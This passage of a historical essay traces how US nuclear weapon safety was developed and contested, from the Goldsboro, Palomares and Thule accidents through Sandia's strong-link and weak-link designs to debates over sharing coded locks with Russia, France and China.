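Kidder thought that careful planning could halve each number. But someone who wanted every warhead to have every feature, and would not retire any early, could use the same analysis to justify a program of 100 tests. Kidder's low figure depended partly on his choice of which weapons to keep, and also on rules for handling them. He wanted to ban flights carrying nuclear weapons in peacetime, which would remove much of the need for fire-resistant cores, since 84 percent of the recorded accidents involved aircraft.

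Hardly any of these tests were needed to check whether a weapon was one-point safe. Kidder judged that designers could do this under a yield limit as low as twenty pounds of high explosive, so a treaty could allow these checks and still ban nearly all nuclear explosions. Carter's administration, drawing on the laboratories' experience during the moratorium, had decided to permit experiments of up to 100 pounds under the test ban it was negotiating. The large tests, some preferably at the existing legal limit of 150 kilotons, were meant to show that a weapon would still work after designers had made it safer.

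Safety arguments for large tests are therefore mostly arguments about reliability. The government may well need a full test if it insists that a modified warhead perform as dependably as the old one, as the Los Alamos designers found in 1960. It can improve safety without one by retiring the warhead, keeping it off aircraft or accepting less certainty about its yield. Each of these options has a military disadvantage, and the grounding of the B28 showed that the disadvantage could be serious.

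Miller and colleagues, writing before Kidder's reports on safety, had made the best case for continued testing. A third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment, and in three-quarters of those cases testing had revealed the problem. They argued that no weapon is "thoroughly tested" and that designers' judgment would decay within three to five years without new tests. They acknowledged that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but thought this was possible only because the designers had experience of testing. Their laboratory's work depended on testing, but so did the work of Kidder's laboratory, and he reached a different conclusion about safety.

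Kidder replied that aging generally harms a warhead's reliability rather than its safety, and that safety problems are in the design from the start. This weakens the case for repeatedly testing old weapons, but designers may still have missed flaws. In 1990 he listed three types of nuclear artillery shell that did not fully meet the nuclear safety requirements, one of which had been in service since 1963. The remedy for all three was a modification that needed no nuclear test, and the military had made them safe by other means in the meantime.

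Kidder's estimate was soon out of date, because President Bush announced large cuts in nuclear weapons in September 1991. Three senators asked for another, and Kidder updated his assessment that December. By 1995, designers could no longer test new designs, and the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons programs, argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that safety upgrades would now reduce reliability. It also argued that the risks of producing new weapons and disposing of their waste probably outweighed any gain. The claim about overall risk is hard to verify, but Los Alamos had faced the same reliability problem in 1960, when it had a safe design on paper and no way to find out whether it would work.

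## How was accidental detonation made less likely, and why did it take decades?

One-point safety does not help if an accident sends electricity to all of a nuclear weapon's detonators together, as in normal firing. The weapon would then explode with its full force. Three bomber crashes between 1961 and 1968 convinced some engineers at Sandia that the switches meant to prevent this were inadequate. They had a better arrangement by the middle of 1969, but some American weapons still lacked it in 1990.

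### Goldsboro

In the early 1960s Strategic Air Command kept some of its bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack on its bases could not destroy the whole fleet. On January 24, 1961, the right wing of one of these bombers, a B-52, failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two thermonuclear bombs separated from the plane as it broke up, at an altitude between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One came down under its parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart in waterlogged farmland, where searchers dug 50 feet down without recovering a part that contained uranium. Neither bomb exploded, but three of the eight crew members died.

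*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a Sandia paper, reprints the official summary of the accident, which doesn't mention the bombs' safety devices. Stevens discussed the accident in a classified version of his history, but secrecy rules issued in 1997 kept him from going beyond the official text in public. He could reveal that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, and that the kits were in the pipeline when the plane crashed. The military took that type of bomb off deployment until the Air Force had installed the kits.

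In 1962 the physicist Ralph Lapp claimed in a book that five of the six safety devices on one of the bombs had failed. Parker Jones, who supervised a safety division in Stevens's department, wrote a memorandum in 1969 to correct him. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained it, and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. Jones counted four safety devices on the bomb that landed under its parachute and thought that only one of them, a low-voltage switch, had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could credibly have armed the bomb, and he concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

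It is harder to judge how close the other bomb came to detonating. Jack ReVelle, the officer who led the disposal team, remembered a sergeant telling him that its switch was set to "arm." According to an analysis declassified later, the impact had turned the indicator to that position but had also damaged the electrical contacts, so the bomb could not have fired.

These accounts agree that the bomb with the parachute was one switch away from exploding. How close that was depends on how likely the breaking aircraft was to send the wrong current to the switch, which nobody could measure afterwards. The number of devices that failed is less informative than it sounds, because some of them were meant to keep a bomb safe only until it was dropped, and this one had been dropped, though by accident. Donnell likewise concludes that sensors cannot easily distinguish an accidental fall from a deliberate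 one. The environmental sensors that Sandia had promoted in the 1950s were therefore not enough for bombs, and engineers also needed some sign that a person intended the bomb to go off.

### Palomares and Thule

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker that was refueling it over Palomares, on the coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven men in the two aircraft died, and the bomber's four thermonuclear bombs fell. *From Nuclear Weapons to Global Security*, a history of Sandia (Olmstead and Johnson 2024), reports that one bomb landed under its parachute with little damage. Two others hit the ground at about 325 and 225 feet per second, and the conventional explosive in each went off and scattered plutonium over several hundred acres. Sandia's engineers calculated where the fourth had probably fallen, and the Navy recovered it from the sea in April. The United States removed about 1,400 tons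 of contaminated soil and vegetation.

On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing contaminated ice, snow and wreckage.

Strategic Air Command had cut back its airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. According to Stevens, the first cut was supposedly made to save money, because missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. Grounding the loaded bombers did more for safety in 1968 than any change to the bombs could have done that year. But it did not protect aircraft on ground alert, where a fuel fire was the main danger. In December 1964, a B-58 had slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard, and parts of all five had burned.

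Engineers knew little about how a weapon's electrical system behaved in a fire. Donnell writes that designers had assumed soldered joints would come apart and cut the circuit, and that a short circuit would leave the weapon a dud. They had no technical basis for either assumption, and some short circuits caused further faults.

After Palomares, the Air Force asked a committee under the physicist Edward Teller for remedies. In 1966 the committee recommended urgently studying mechanical safing and, if feasible, fitting it to every nuclear bomb. Livermore had a candidate device ready by December. The following March, Jack Howard of Sandia urged Teller in a letter to think hard before adopting it, because it combined safety with use control.

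Stevens explains that Sandia kept safety switches and coded locks separate because they had to operate at different times. A safety switch should keep the circuit disconnected until as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a coded lock should be released as soon as a genuine order arrives, so that the force is ready. A single device would have to compromise between these aims. The objection was reasonable, but it helped to stall the only proposal then under discussion for refitting every bomb. At its second and last meeting, in February 1967, Teller's committee asked for better instruments to detect plutonium and for devices to locate crashes and lost weapons.

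Late in 1967 Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore branch, circulated a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety," in which he pointed out that the laboratory assigned far fewer people to safety than to reliability. Managers recalled the paper and kept one copy on file. Stevens thought the paper was unfair to Sandia's record and potentially damaging. But about five weeks after Thule, Howard called what Stevens believes was the laboratory's first management review of nuclear safety, and he made sure Brumleve attended.

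### One in a billion and one in a million

The review took place while Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who set the four-pound standard for one-point safety, was working on a standard for electrical failures. A typical specification of the time allowed one chance in a million that a warhead's components would fail and set it off before use, but it did not say whether this meant per weapon or per accident. If the figure applied to each weapon, Walske reasoned, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would carry a risk of about one in a hundred, which no politician could accept. Sandia's designers had meant the figure to apply to each accident.

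Walske's letter of March 14, 1968, therefore set two limits on the chance of a nuclear detonation before launch or release. In normal conditions, such as storage, transport and maintenance, the chance that a weapon's own components would cause one must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the chance must not exceed one in a million for each weapon exposed. For 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total chance of one in 100,000 that any will ever detonate in normal conditions. The total risk from accidents depends on how many there are. If thirty accidents each exposed one weapon that just met the limit, the combined risk would be about three in 100,000. Halving the number of accidents would reduce that risk as much as halving the chance of detonation in each one.

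Two weaknesses in the letter help to explain the slow progress of the next two decades. Walske wrote that he understood the standards would not add to development times or costs, so nobody had set aside money to meet them. He had also written them for future weapons, although the accidents were happening to weapons already on bombers.

In July 1968 Sandia created a nuclear safety department under Stevens. He asked for about half a dozen engineers of his own choosing and enough money for two years. In return, he accepted the challenge of making weapons safer by orders of magnitude rather than tens of percent, with the group to be disbanded if he failed.

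### Making the failure predictable

Stevens's group began by testing whether engineers could calculate how a weapon might fail. A real wiring diagram would have been classified, so they drew one for an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early weapons. Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far more potential paths to failure than anyone could examine. Stevens was also skeptical of military contractors who claimed tiny probabilities, such as one in 100 billion, that no data could support.

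The engineers therefore looked for a design whose behavior they could predict without foreseeing every accident. They had the basic idea by mid-1969 and briefed the Defense Department on it by late 1970. It rests on three principles:

- *Isolation.* A barrier surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear detonation and keeps out any electricity that could operate them. Engineers call the protected space an exclusion region.
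- *Incompatibility.* The weapon responds only to energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to reproduce, such as the pattern of pulses that opens a strong link.
- *Inoperability.* When conditions become severe enough, some essential part fails for good, and the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

Suppose a bomb lies in burning fuel. The wiring outside the exclusion region may melt, short-circuit and carry stray current in unpredictable ways. The strong links, which are the only gates in the barrier, stay closed because the current does not have the right pattern. As the heat reaches the inside, a weak link fails because of a basic property of its material, such as its melting point. If the fire goes on, the strong links and the barrier may eventually fail too, but by then the weapon is inoperable. The engineers need to be sure that the weak link always fails first,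 but they do not need to know how hot the fire will get or how long it will last.

This depends partly on where the parts are. A weak link at the cool end of a bomb might survive while the strong link at the hot end burned through. *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a summary of a Sandia conference tutorial, lists "collocation", or placing the parts together, as part of the modern approach, along with strong links, weak links and barriers. Sandia describes weapons of this kind as having enhanced nuclear detonation safety.

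Between 1969 and 1972 the laboratory tested materials from weapon components by heating and damaging them. The plastics that insulate wires and circuit boards charred, and the char conducted electricity. The engineers had to expect connections between circuits that were supposed to be separate in every combination of board and plastic they tried, within a certain range of temperatures and times. One of the damaged boards came from the warhead for the Walleye glide bomb, which had just entered production. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall the roughly five units already delivered, and it added fuses to the design. The laboratory could fix this problem quickly because almost none of the warheads had reached the military.

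### Why independence matters

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) explains how Sandia now connects these devices to Walske's numbers. A weapon has three layers of protection, and designers claim that each fails no more than once in a thousand times. In normal conditions all three are in place, and multiplying their failure rates gives one in a billion. In an accident the designers count on only two, which gives one in a million.

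Multiplying the failure probabilities of safety layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. If two strong links each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for separate reasons, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If a shared cause, such as a bad batch of metal or a crushing blow, also has a one-in-100,000 chance of disabling both, the total rises to about 11 in a million.

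| Chance that each link fails for its own reasons | Chance of a shared failure | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1.1 in a million |

If a single cause can make both links fail together, and it is a hundred times rarer than either link's own failures, accidental detonation is eleven times as likely as the standard allows. Reducing that risk depends on making the shared cause rarer, since making each link ten times more reliable hardly helps. At Goldsboro, if Jones was right, one event defeated three of the four safety devices at once, so having four gave a false sense of security.

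Designers therefore try to make the layers different. Brewer's list of methods includes using different materials, kinds of energy and design teams, and placing the parts in separate locations. Separating the parts conflicts with the need to keep a weak link close to the strong link it protects, so designers have to keep each pair together when they separate the layers.

It is much harder to show that a shared failure is as rare as one in 10 million. As with one-point safety, testing alone cannot establish even a single layer's failure probability. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence that one layer meets its one-in-a-thousand target, and only for one set of conditions. He acknowledges that Sandia "asserts" its numbers based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment.

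Stevens had reached a similar position around 1970, when he and a colleague at Livermore agreed not to attach probabilities to their safety analyses. He preferred to put the hardware on a table, predict how it would behave and invite skeptics to prove him wrong. This was more honest than quoting a tiny probability, but it left the military to decide how much a safer weapon was worth without a figure for how much safer it was.

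A dispute over the Safeguard missile defense system showed that a numerical estimate could miss a hazard. In 1972 an Army safety committee, on Sandia's advice, found that the electrical equipment the Army had designed for use with the warheads did not meet the qualitative safety standard. The Army appealed to Walske with an estimate that was looser than his one-in-a-million standard, and the committee's chairman told him that its members did not use numerical standards anyway. Walske ordered a proper assessment, and Jack Hickman, one of Stevens's engineers, found that a single electrical fault could trigger the launch functions of the Sprint missile. The Army corrected this problem, but others would have taken too long to fix, so it barred crews from connecting the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo. The rule made operations harder but let deployment go ahead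 on time.

### The campaign to refit old weapons

By the end of 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, had reviewed the stockpile in light of the fire tests. Since the mid-1960s, when the existing safety switches responded to ordinary direct current, he had wanted switches that needed a distinctive signal. He concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk and proposed fitting the new safety system to the B28, B43 and B57 bombs and an early version of the B61.

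The first resistance came from his own laboratory. On February 1, 1974, one of his colleagues presented the plan to Sandia's senior managers, whose reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. Two vice presidents argued that refitting the bombs would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Howard, who had championed safety after Palomares, apparently stayed out of the debate.

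Glenn Fowler, the vice president above Peurifoy, backed him. In April the two men took their case to General Ernest Graves, who ran the government's nuclear weapons program in Washington, and got no commitment. On November 15, 1974, Fowler wrote a letter recommending a ten-year program that would retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others with new models. Until that work was done, he wanted the government to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risks and to restrict quick reaction alert with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons."

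After the letter, officials could no longer say that nobody had warned them. Some people in the Pentagon called it the Halloween letter because of the shock it gave Don Cotter, who had once carried Sandia's first coded locks around Washington and was now the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. Cotter and Graves came to Albuquerque to see an exhibit of components that had been through fires and crashes, with commentary by Stan Spray, who led the group that had developed strong and weak links. According to Stevens, both men were very angry. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon acted to require a much less sensitive explosive in the B77, the only new weapon then in development. The change would have made the B77 safer, but it did not apply to existing weapons, and the government later canceled the B77.

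The Pentagon responded mainly by asking for detailed safety studies of each weapon, which Stevens considered a way of stalling. One joint study of the stockpile's safety ran through 1975 and 1976, and the Joint Chiefs had their own study of improvements from 1975 to 1977. Sandia tried a new initiative in the fall of 1977 and was still giving briefings and testimony on improving the stockpile in 1981. Spray kept showing his exhibit, known as the Burned Board briefing. He and his colleagues had given the briefing about 245 times by mid-1985, and about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990.

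### Why the military could wait

Stevens took part in this dispute as a partisan, and he gives the services' reasoning less space than his own side's. But the services had reasons for their position. Refitting thousands of bombs would take money from new weapons and keep some bombs off alert during the work. Replacement seemed sensible when new models were on the way, though the B77's cancellation showed the risk of waiting. No accident so far had caused a nuclear explosion, and safety rules limited what crews could do with the weapons. An officer who trusted those rules would struggle to see why a one-in-a-million standard written for future weapons made his current ones unacceptable.

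Rules were a poor substitute for safety hardware in an aircraft fire, because they could not control what the fire did to a weapon. New hardware did not help either if the rules allowed crews to bypass it. The first weapon to have the complete new safety system was a version of the B61, and some of those bombs went on quick reaction alert under aging F-4 fighters in Europe. The F-4 had no equipment to send the strong link's signal in flight. Stevens wanted the crew to send it from the ground as late as possible, when they entered the code for the lock. The Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when crews loaded the bomb, so these bombs stood on alert in peacetime without one of their two protections against an accidental detonation. Stevens's staff took the matter to higher management, but he later thought they might not have taken it high enough.

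By contrast, the civilian agency moved quickly when it controlled the operation itself and did not have to persuade another department that the risk was worth the expense. From 1973 to 1977 Stevens and others studied how the agency transported nuclear weapons and found that aircraft crashes at takeoff and landing were the greatest danger. The agency stopped shipping plutonium weapons by air and improved the insulation of its railcars.

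The safety campaign also lacked the President's order, dedicated money and congressional committee with firsthand knowledge of the problem that had pushed the coded locks forward in 1962. Even with that support, the locks took until the mid-1970s to cover Europe. Peurifoy began with a letter from a laboratory vice president to an official who did not want to receive it. His evidence was also harder to appreciate than the sight of an American sentry alone on a runway. Anyone could picture a pilot stealing a plane, but people worried about charred plastic only after seeing an exhibit of burned circuit boards.

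### The Drell panel

The weapons Fowler had worried about were still a problem sixteen years later. From 1988 to 1990, Stevens and his colleagues were involved in a dispute over the warhead on SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In June 1990, after the laboratory directors had gone to Congress, Defense Secretary Cheney ordered the missiles removed from the alert bombers.

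The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists to review the safety of the whole stockpile: Sidney Drell, the chairman; Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; and John Foster, the former Livermore director who had worked on the first locks. They reported in December, and their doubts about some warheads gave outside support to what Sandia's safety engineers had been saying since 1974.

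The panel also had to consider that a fire or a hard impact could set off a weapon's conventional explosive and scatter plutonium, as at Palomares and Thule. Strong and weak links, which keep stray electricity from firing a weapon, cannot prevent this. Stevens had proposed a bomb that could survive such accidents, and from 1968 to 1970 Sandia and Los Alamos worked on one with a very strong, insulated case. It would have been several inches wider, and heavier as a result, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it. A less sensitive explosive became the practical answer, and Peurifoy included it in his refitting plan.

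Kidder found that Trident's warheads did not use insensitive high explosive. It releases less energy for its weight than the conventional kind, which matters more on a missile than on a bomb. Crews have to load and unload the missiles in port, where an accident could contaminate a harbor. One argument for making an exception for Trident was that most nuclear accidents had involved aircraft, and a submarine's missiles seldom leave their tubes.

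Many of the older weapons never got strong links. The government retired them instead, an alternative Fowler had offered in 1974, and the end of the Cold War made retiring them much easier. In September 1991 President Bush took the bombers off alert, which ended the situation that had worried Peurifoy most.

### Good engineering or good luck?

Donnell, giving the official view, reports that the United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents, some extremely violent, and that none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is impressive and consistent with the weapons being well designed, but it is also consistent with a good deal of luck. If all 32 accidents had been equally dangerous, the absence of detonations would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a chance of detonation above about 9 percent per accident, whereas the standard is one in a million. The evidence is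 weaker still because several of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear capsules.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used near misses to compare two schools of thought about dangerous technology. One holds that a well-run organization can prevent serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, duplicate its safeguards and learn from mistakes. The other, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that in complicated systems with little slack, small failures will eventually combine in unforeseen ways. Sagan had expected the history of American nuclear weapons to favor the first view, but found that it gave more support to Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin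 the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing that war had begun.

In that case an extra safeguard had created the danger. Sagan's argument about organizations resembles the arithmetic of the strong links, because duplicate safeguards can share a weakness or interfere with each other, and people who know there is a backup may take less care. He also thought that organizations learn poorly from near misses because those involved have reasons to hide them or to treat them as proof that the system works. The objection by Sandia's managers that refitting the bombs would suggest the laboratory had been imperfect gives his view some support.

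Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) centers on an accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A technician dropped a socket into a Titan II missile silo, which punctured one of the missile's fuel tanks. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its thermonuclear warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. Schlosser admires Peurifoy and the other engineers who pressed for safer weapons, and he thinks luck as well as skill has kept an American weapon from exploding by accident.

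Neither writer can measure how large a part that luck played, and Donnell cannot show that the weapons in those accidents met the one-in-a-million standard. A history of near misses can also mislead, because it is easy to count the safety devices that failed and forget that another one worked. But Sandia's safety engineers agreed with the critics on the main point. They treated the accidents as warnings and did not accept the lack of a nuclear explosion as proof that the old switches were adequate.

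Sandia now teaches the briefing that angered Cotter and Graves. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* describes it as a tutorial for system safety specialists, still in use more than seventy years after Hiroshima. The briefing opens with the worst American accidents, and according to the summary, Schlosser refers to it in his book.

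## Has the United States shared these technologies with other nuclear states?

Coded locks, the two-person rule and the safety principles that Sandia teaches apply to any country's nuclear weapons. The United States has shared some of this knowledge with other nuclear states, but seldom the equipment. In 1962 American officials described the locks in public, where the Soviet government could read about them. From 1970 the United States advised France on safety procedures under a secret arrangement that mainly concerned missiles. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for containers, fences and railcars to protect Russian weapons. It refused a Chinese request for help with locks. It apparently gave Pakistan some help after 2001, although Pakistan's government disputes press accounts of how much.

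### Reasons to help and reasons not to

An accidental nuclear explosion in Russia or Pakistan could kill many people, and a frightened government might mistake it for an attack. Terrorists who stole a bomb could use it anywhere. The United States therefore benefits when other countries' weapons are safe, even if it would rather those countries had none.

Secrecy makes these technologies hard to share. An engineer cannot judge whether a safety switch will protect a bomb in a fire without knowing where the bomb's parts are, and the bomb's owners will not want to tell a foreigner. The engineer may also reveal how American locks work, and perhaps how to get past them. A country that accepted a finished lock would have to trust that the supplier had not kept a way to jam it. Even Britain, which buys its submarine missiles from the United States, insists that its deterrent is fully independent.

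Some objections are political. *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in February 2005, records the view that any assistance would signal acceptance of the two countries' nuclear weapons. The help might also improve those weapons in unforeseen ways.

The report also raised the concern that measures against unauthorized use could make weapons "more deployable or usable." A government that keeps its warheads in a vault, apart from its aircraft, has little need for coded locks, but if it gets them, it may feel able to load the warheads onto the aircraft. American history supports this concern, since plans for locks were enough for Kennedy to resume shipping warheads to Europe for allied forces.

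### What the treaty forbids

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, adds a legal difficulty. In its first article, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it set off a nuclear explosion before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify, so India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states even though both have nuclear weapons.

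The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not obviously forbid helping France, Russia or China with locks, because a lock is not a weapon and gives a country no control over any weapon it did not already own. The answer is less clear for Pakistan, which the treaty treats as a non-nuclear-weapon state. One could argue that a lock helps such a state acquire a usable arsenal, or that the arsenal already exists and the lock only makes it harder to use.

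In a law for fiscal year 2003, Congress made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan to set up modern systems to protect their nuclear devices from theft, accident and unauthorized use, and to work with them on this where appropriate. Any help had to be consistent with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and talks on the subject would not amount to recognizing either country as a nuclear-weapon state. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless found that American law and policy ruled out many kinds of aid to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. It thought help with guarding nuclear material was more feasible than help with the weapons themselves.

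### Ding's explanation

*Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines the conditions under which such transfers succeed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review that summarizes his work, Ding compared cases in which the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and cases in which cooperation failed. He stressed the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. Because each side risks exposing sensitive information, sharing a complex technology takes close technical cooperation and considerable trust, and by implication a simple one takes less of both.

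American locks became harder to share as they improved. Another state could build a combination lock to cover the socket for a bomb's arming plug from the idea alone, without telling the Americans anything about its bomb. But a lock that disables the warhead when somebody tampers with it has to suit that particular warhead, so an adviser could not help much without knowing the warhead's design.

### The Soviet Union and Russia

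American officials described the locks publicly in 1962, when the project was new and most of the locks did not yet exist. But they still preferred not to publish details about the custody of weapons on allied aircraft.

A Soviet reader could learn from a public description that a weapon could have a coded lock and that the Americans thought this worth paying for, but not how to wire one. Soviet engineers who could build a warhead could presumably design a switch for it, so the idea may have been the useful part. The Soviet government could use the description without asking for help, admitting to a problem or letting an American near its weapons. For the same reason, the United States got nothing back and could not tell from the exchange whether Soviet engineers had acted on it.

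This fits Ding's argument, since the two governments trusted each other very little and shared a simple idea anyway. But it is a weak test, because a public speech or article needs no cooperation from the other side. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a further lesson from Cold War cooperation with the Soviet Union on the locks, that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

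American help became much more direct after 1991, when Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it. The program aimed to destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union, store and move them safely in the meantime, guard against the spread of weapons and materials, and keep weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. The United States supplied storage containers, bullet-proof blankets and secure railcars, and helped build a plutonium storage facility at Mayak.

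Much of the work at Russian sites began with what the Congressional Research Service called quick fixes, such as bars on windows, blast-proof doors and fences. Sensors, cameras and controls on who could enter came later. Energy Department officials found that guards at one site were leaving their posts to gather firewood, so the department gave them blankets. According to Senator Lugar, one of the program's founders, by 2005 it had separated 6,564 Russian warheads from their missiles, put more than 30,000 short-range weapons into storage and found civilian work for thousands of nuclear scientists.

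Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia also worked directly with the Russian weapons institutes in a program to manage the risks that followed the Soviet collapse.

The scale of this help is remarkable, since the two countries had been enemies until shortly before. But it was easier than sharing coded locks for several reasons. Russia had already agreed to reduce its long-range forces, and the main questions were how fast and who would pay. The program helped guard and move weapons that Russia was taking out of service, so Americans did not have to ask whether they were improving an arsenal aimed at them. Neither side seriously feared that gathering weapons in a few places would invite a surprise attack. The program's supporters held as a principle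 that American money should improve physical protection without making Russian forces more capable.

Critics answered that aid for guarding warheads left Russia with more money for other military projects. Others complained that the program moved too slowly, or focused too much on weapons and too little on nuclear material, which they thought was the greater danger.

The program relied more on money and access than on shared secrets. Providing fences and railcars took some trust, because Americans had to visit the sites to inspect the fences, though on Ding's account such simple technologies should not need much. Russia's financial crisis probably mattered as much as trust, since the government could not heat its guardhouses and had strong reasons to let foreigners in.

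### France

American policy was at first to give France no help with its nuclear weapons. President Johnson's White House put this in writing in April 1964, and two years later President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command. President Nixon secretly reversed the policy. The public learned of the reversal in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*, based on interviews with more than 100 former officials.

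William Burr of the National Security Archive later collected declassified American documents on the subject. In the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, he judges that they confirm the essence of Ullman's account, though not every detail. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that the American government gave its own version as soon as Ullman's article appeared.

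| Source | When the help began | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ullman's interviews | 1973 | Missiles, weapon technology and weapon safety |
| US government statements, 1989 | 1972, under an agreement of 1961 that had lapsed in 1966 | Missile effectiveness and survivability, including command and control; from 1985, also safety, security and reliability |
| Documents collected by Burr | Nixon's decision of February 1970 | Missile reliability and safety procedures at first; in 1973 France asked for much more |

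Burr suggests that Ullman's informants misremembered the date or did not know about the early decisions. The government's date of 1972 may refer to the start of regular technical meetings, which would be consistent with a decision in 1970.

Nixon made that decision after meeting President Pompidou, who had come to Washington worried that French missiles might not reach their targets. American officials argued over whether to help with the missiles, but much less over whether to give advice on safety procedures for nuclear weapons. Kissinger, then national security adviser, described the safety advice to Nixon as part of a "political gesture to Paris" that would not require a major change of policy toward other countries. The advice was limited and covered how to handle weapons, not how to design them.

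John Foster, formerly of Livermore, went to Paris for the Pentagon in June 1970 to find out what the French wanted. They asked about more reliable rocket motors, better manufacturing methods and warhead casings that could withstand nuclear effects. Foster refused to help with a system for steering missiles by the stars, because greater accuracy would have let France aim at Soviet missile sites. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, flew home with Foster and urged Kissinger not to help France with its missiles at all.

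Three years later the French defense minister, Robert Galley, asked for much more, including help with missiles that carry several warheads. He also wanted "negative guidance" on the trigger of a French warhead, under which American experts would not hand over a design, which the Atomic Energy Act forbade, but would tell the French whether their own ideas were heading in the right direction. One of Kissinger's aides noted that Galley's requests meant going beyond a limit that the earlier cooperation had respected.

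How far the Americans went is uncertain. Ullman reported that they gave negative guidance. Burr found that the French had asked for it, but that in 1975 another of Kissinger's aides told them the law was an obstacle and the White House had only promised to look at the problem. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* cites the same documents as confirmation of the practice, and notes that former President Giscard d'Estaing mentioned it in his memoirs in 1991. Burr's caution seems right for the period up to 1975, but guidance may have come later, since Ullman thought the cooperation was closest under President Carter. Some may also have gone unrecorded, because Ullman's informants doubted that anyone knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over meals.

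Ullman thought the arrangement had "almost certainly" broken American law. The administration of George H. W. Bush replied that it had complied fully with the Atomic Energy Act and that the exchanges were confidential but not covert, because both governments knew about them. That was a narrow defense, since Ullman's complaint was about what Congress and the public had not known. France's defense ministry confirmed the help but said French nuclear forces did not depend on foreign technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

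The United States gave France sensitive technical help, and a shared opponent seems to explain this better than mutual trust does. France's status as an ally fits Ding's emphasis on trust, but France was also an ally in 1964, when it got nothing. Nixon and Kissinger changed the policy because they thought stronger French forces would make life harder for the Soviet Union. Kissinger did not trust the French very far. In 1973 he wanted to give them "tid-bits" to keep them asking, and to use the rivalry between France and Britain to stop Europe from uniting against American wishes.

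The French case also supports the concern that safety advice can lead to other kinds of help. The White House wanted to improve French missiles from the start, so the wider help was deliberate rather than leaked, and safety was the least controversial part of the package.

### China

Harold Agnew brought Washington a Chinese request for locks. At a banquet there in January 1979, soon after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, he told a Chinese physicist that he was interested in "defense science." He did not know that the physicist, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Invitations to China followed. Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos for private industry, agreed to a return trip on condition that he could see the Lop Nur nuclear test site.

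Agnew went in 1982, by Hecker's dating, and was the first Westerner to do so. The Chinese let him walk through the tunnels and take home rock samples, which Los Alamos analyzed. They asked him many questions about American weapons, and he says he told them very little. They also asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew passed on the request, but Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

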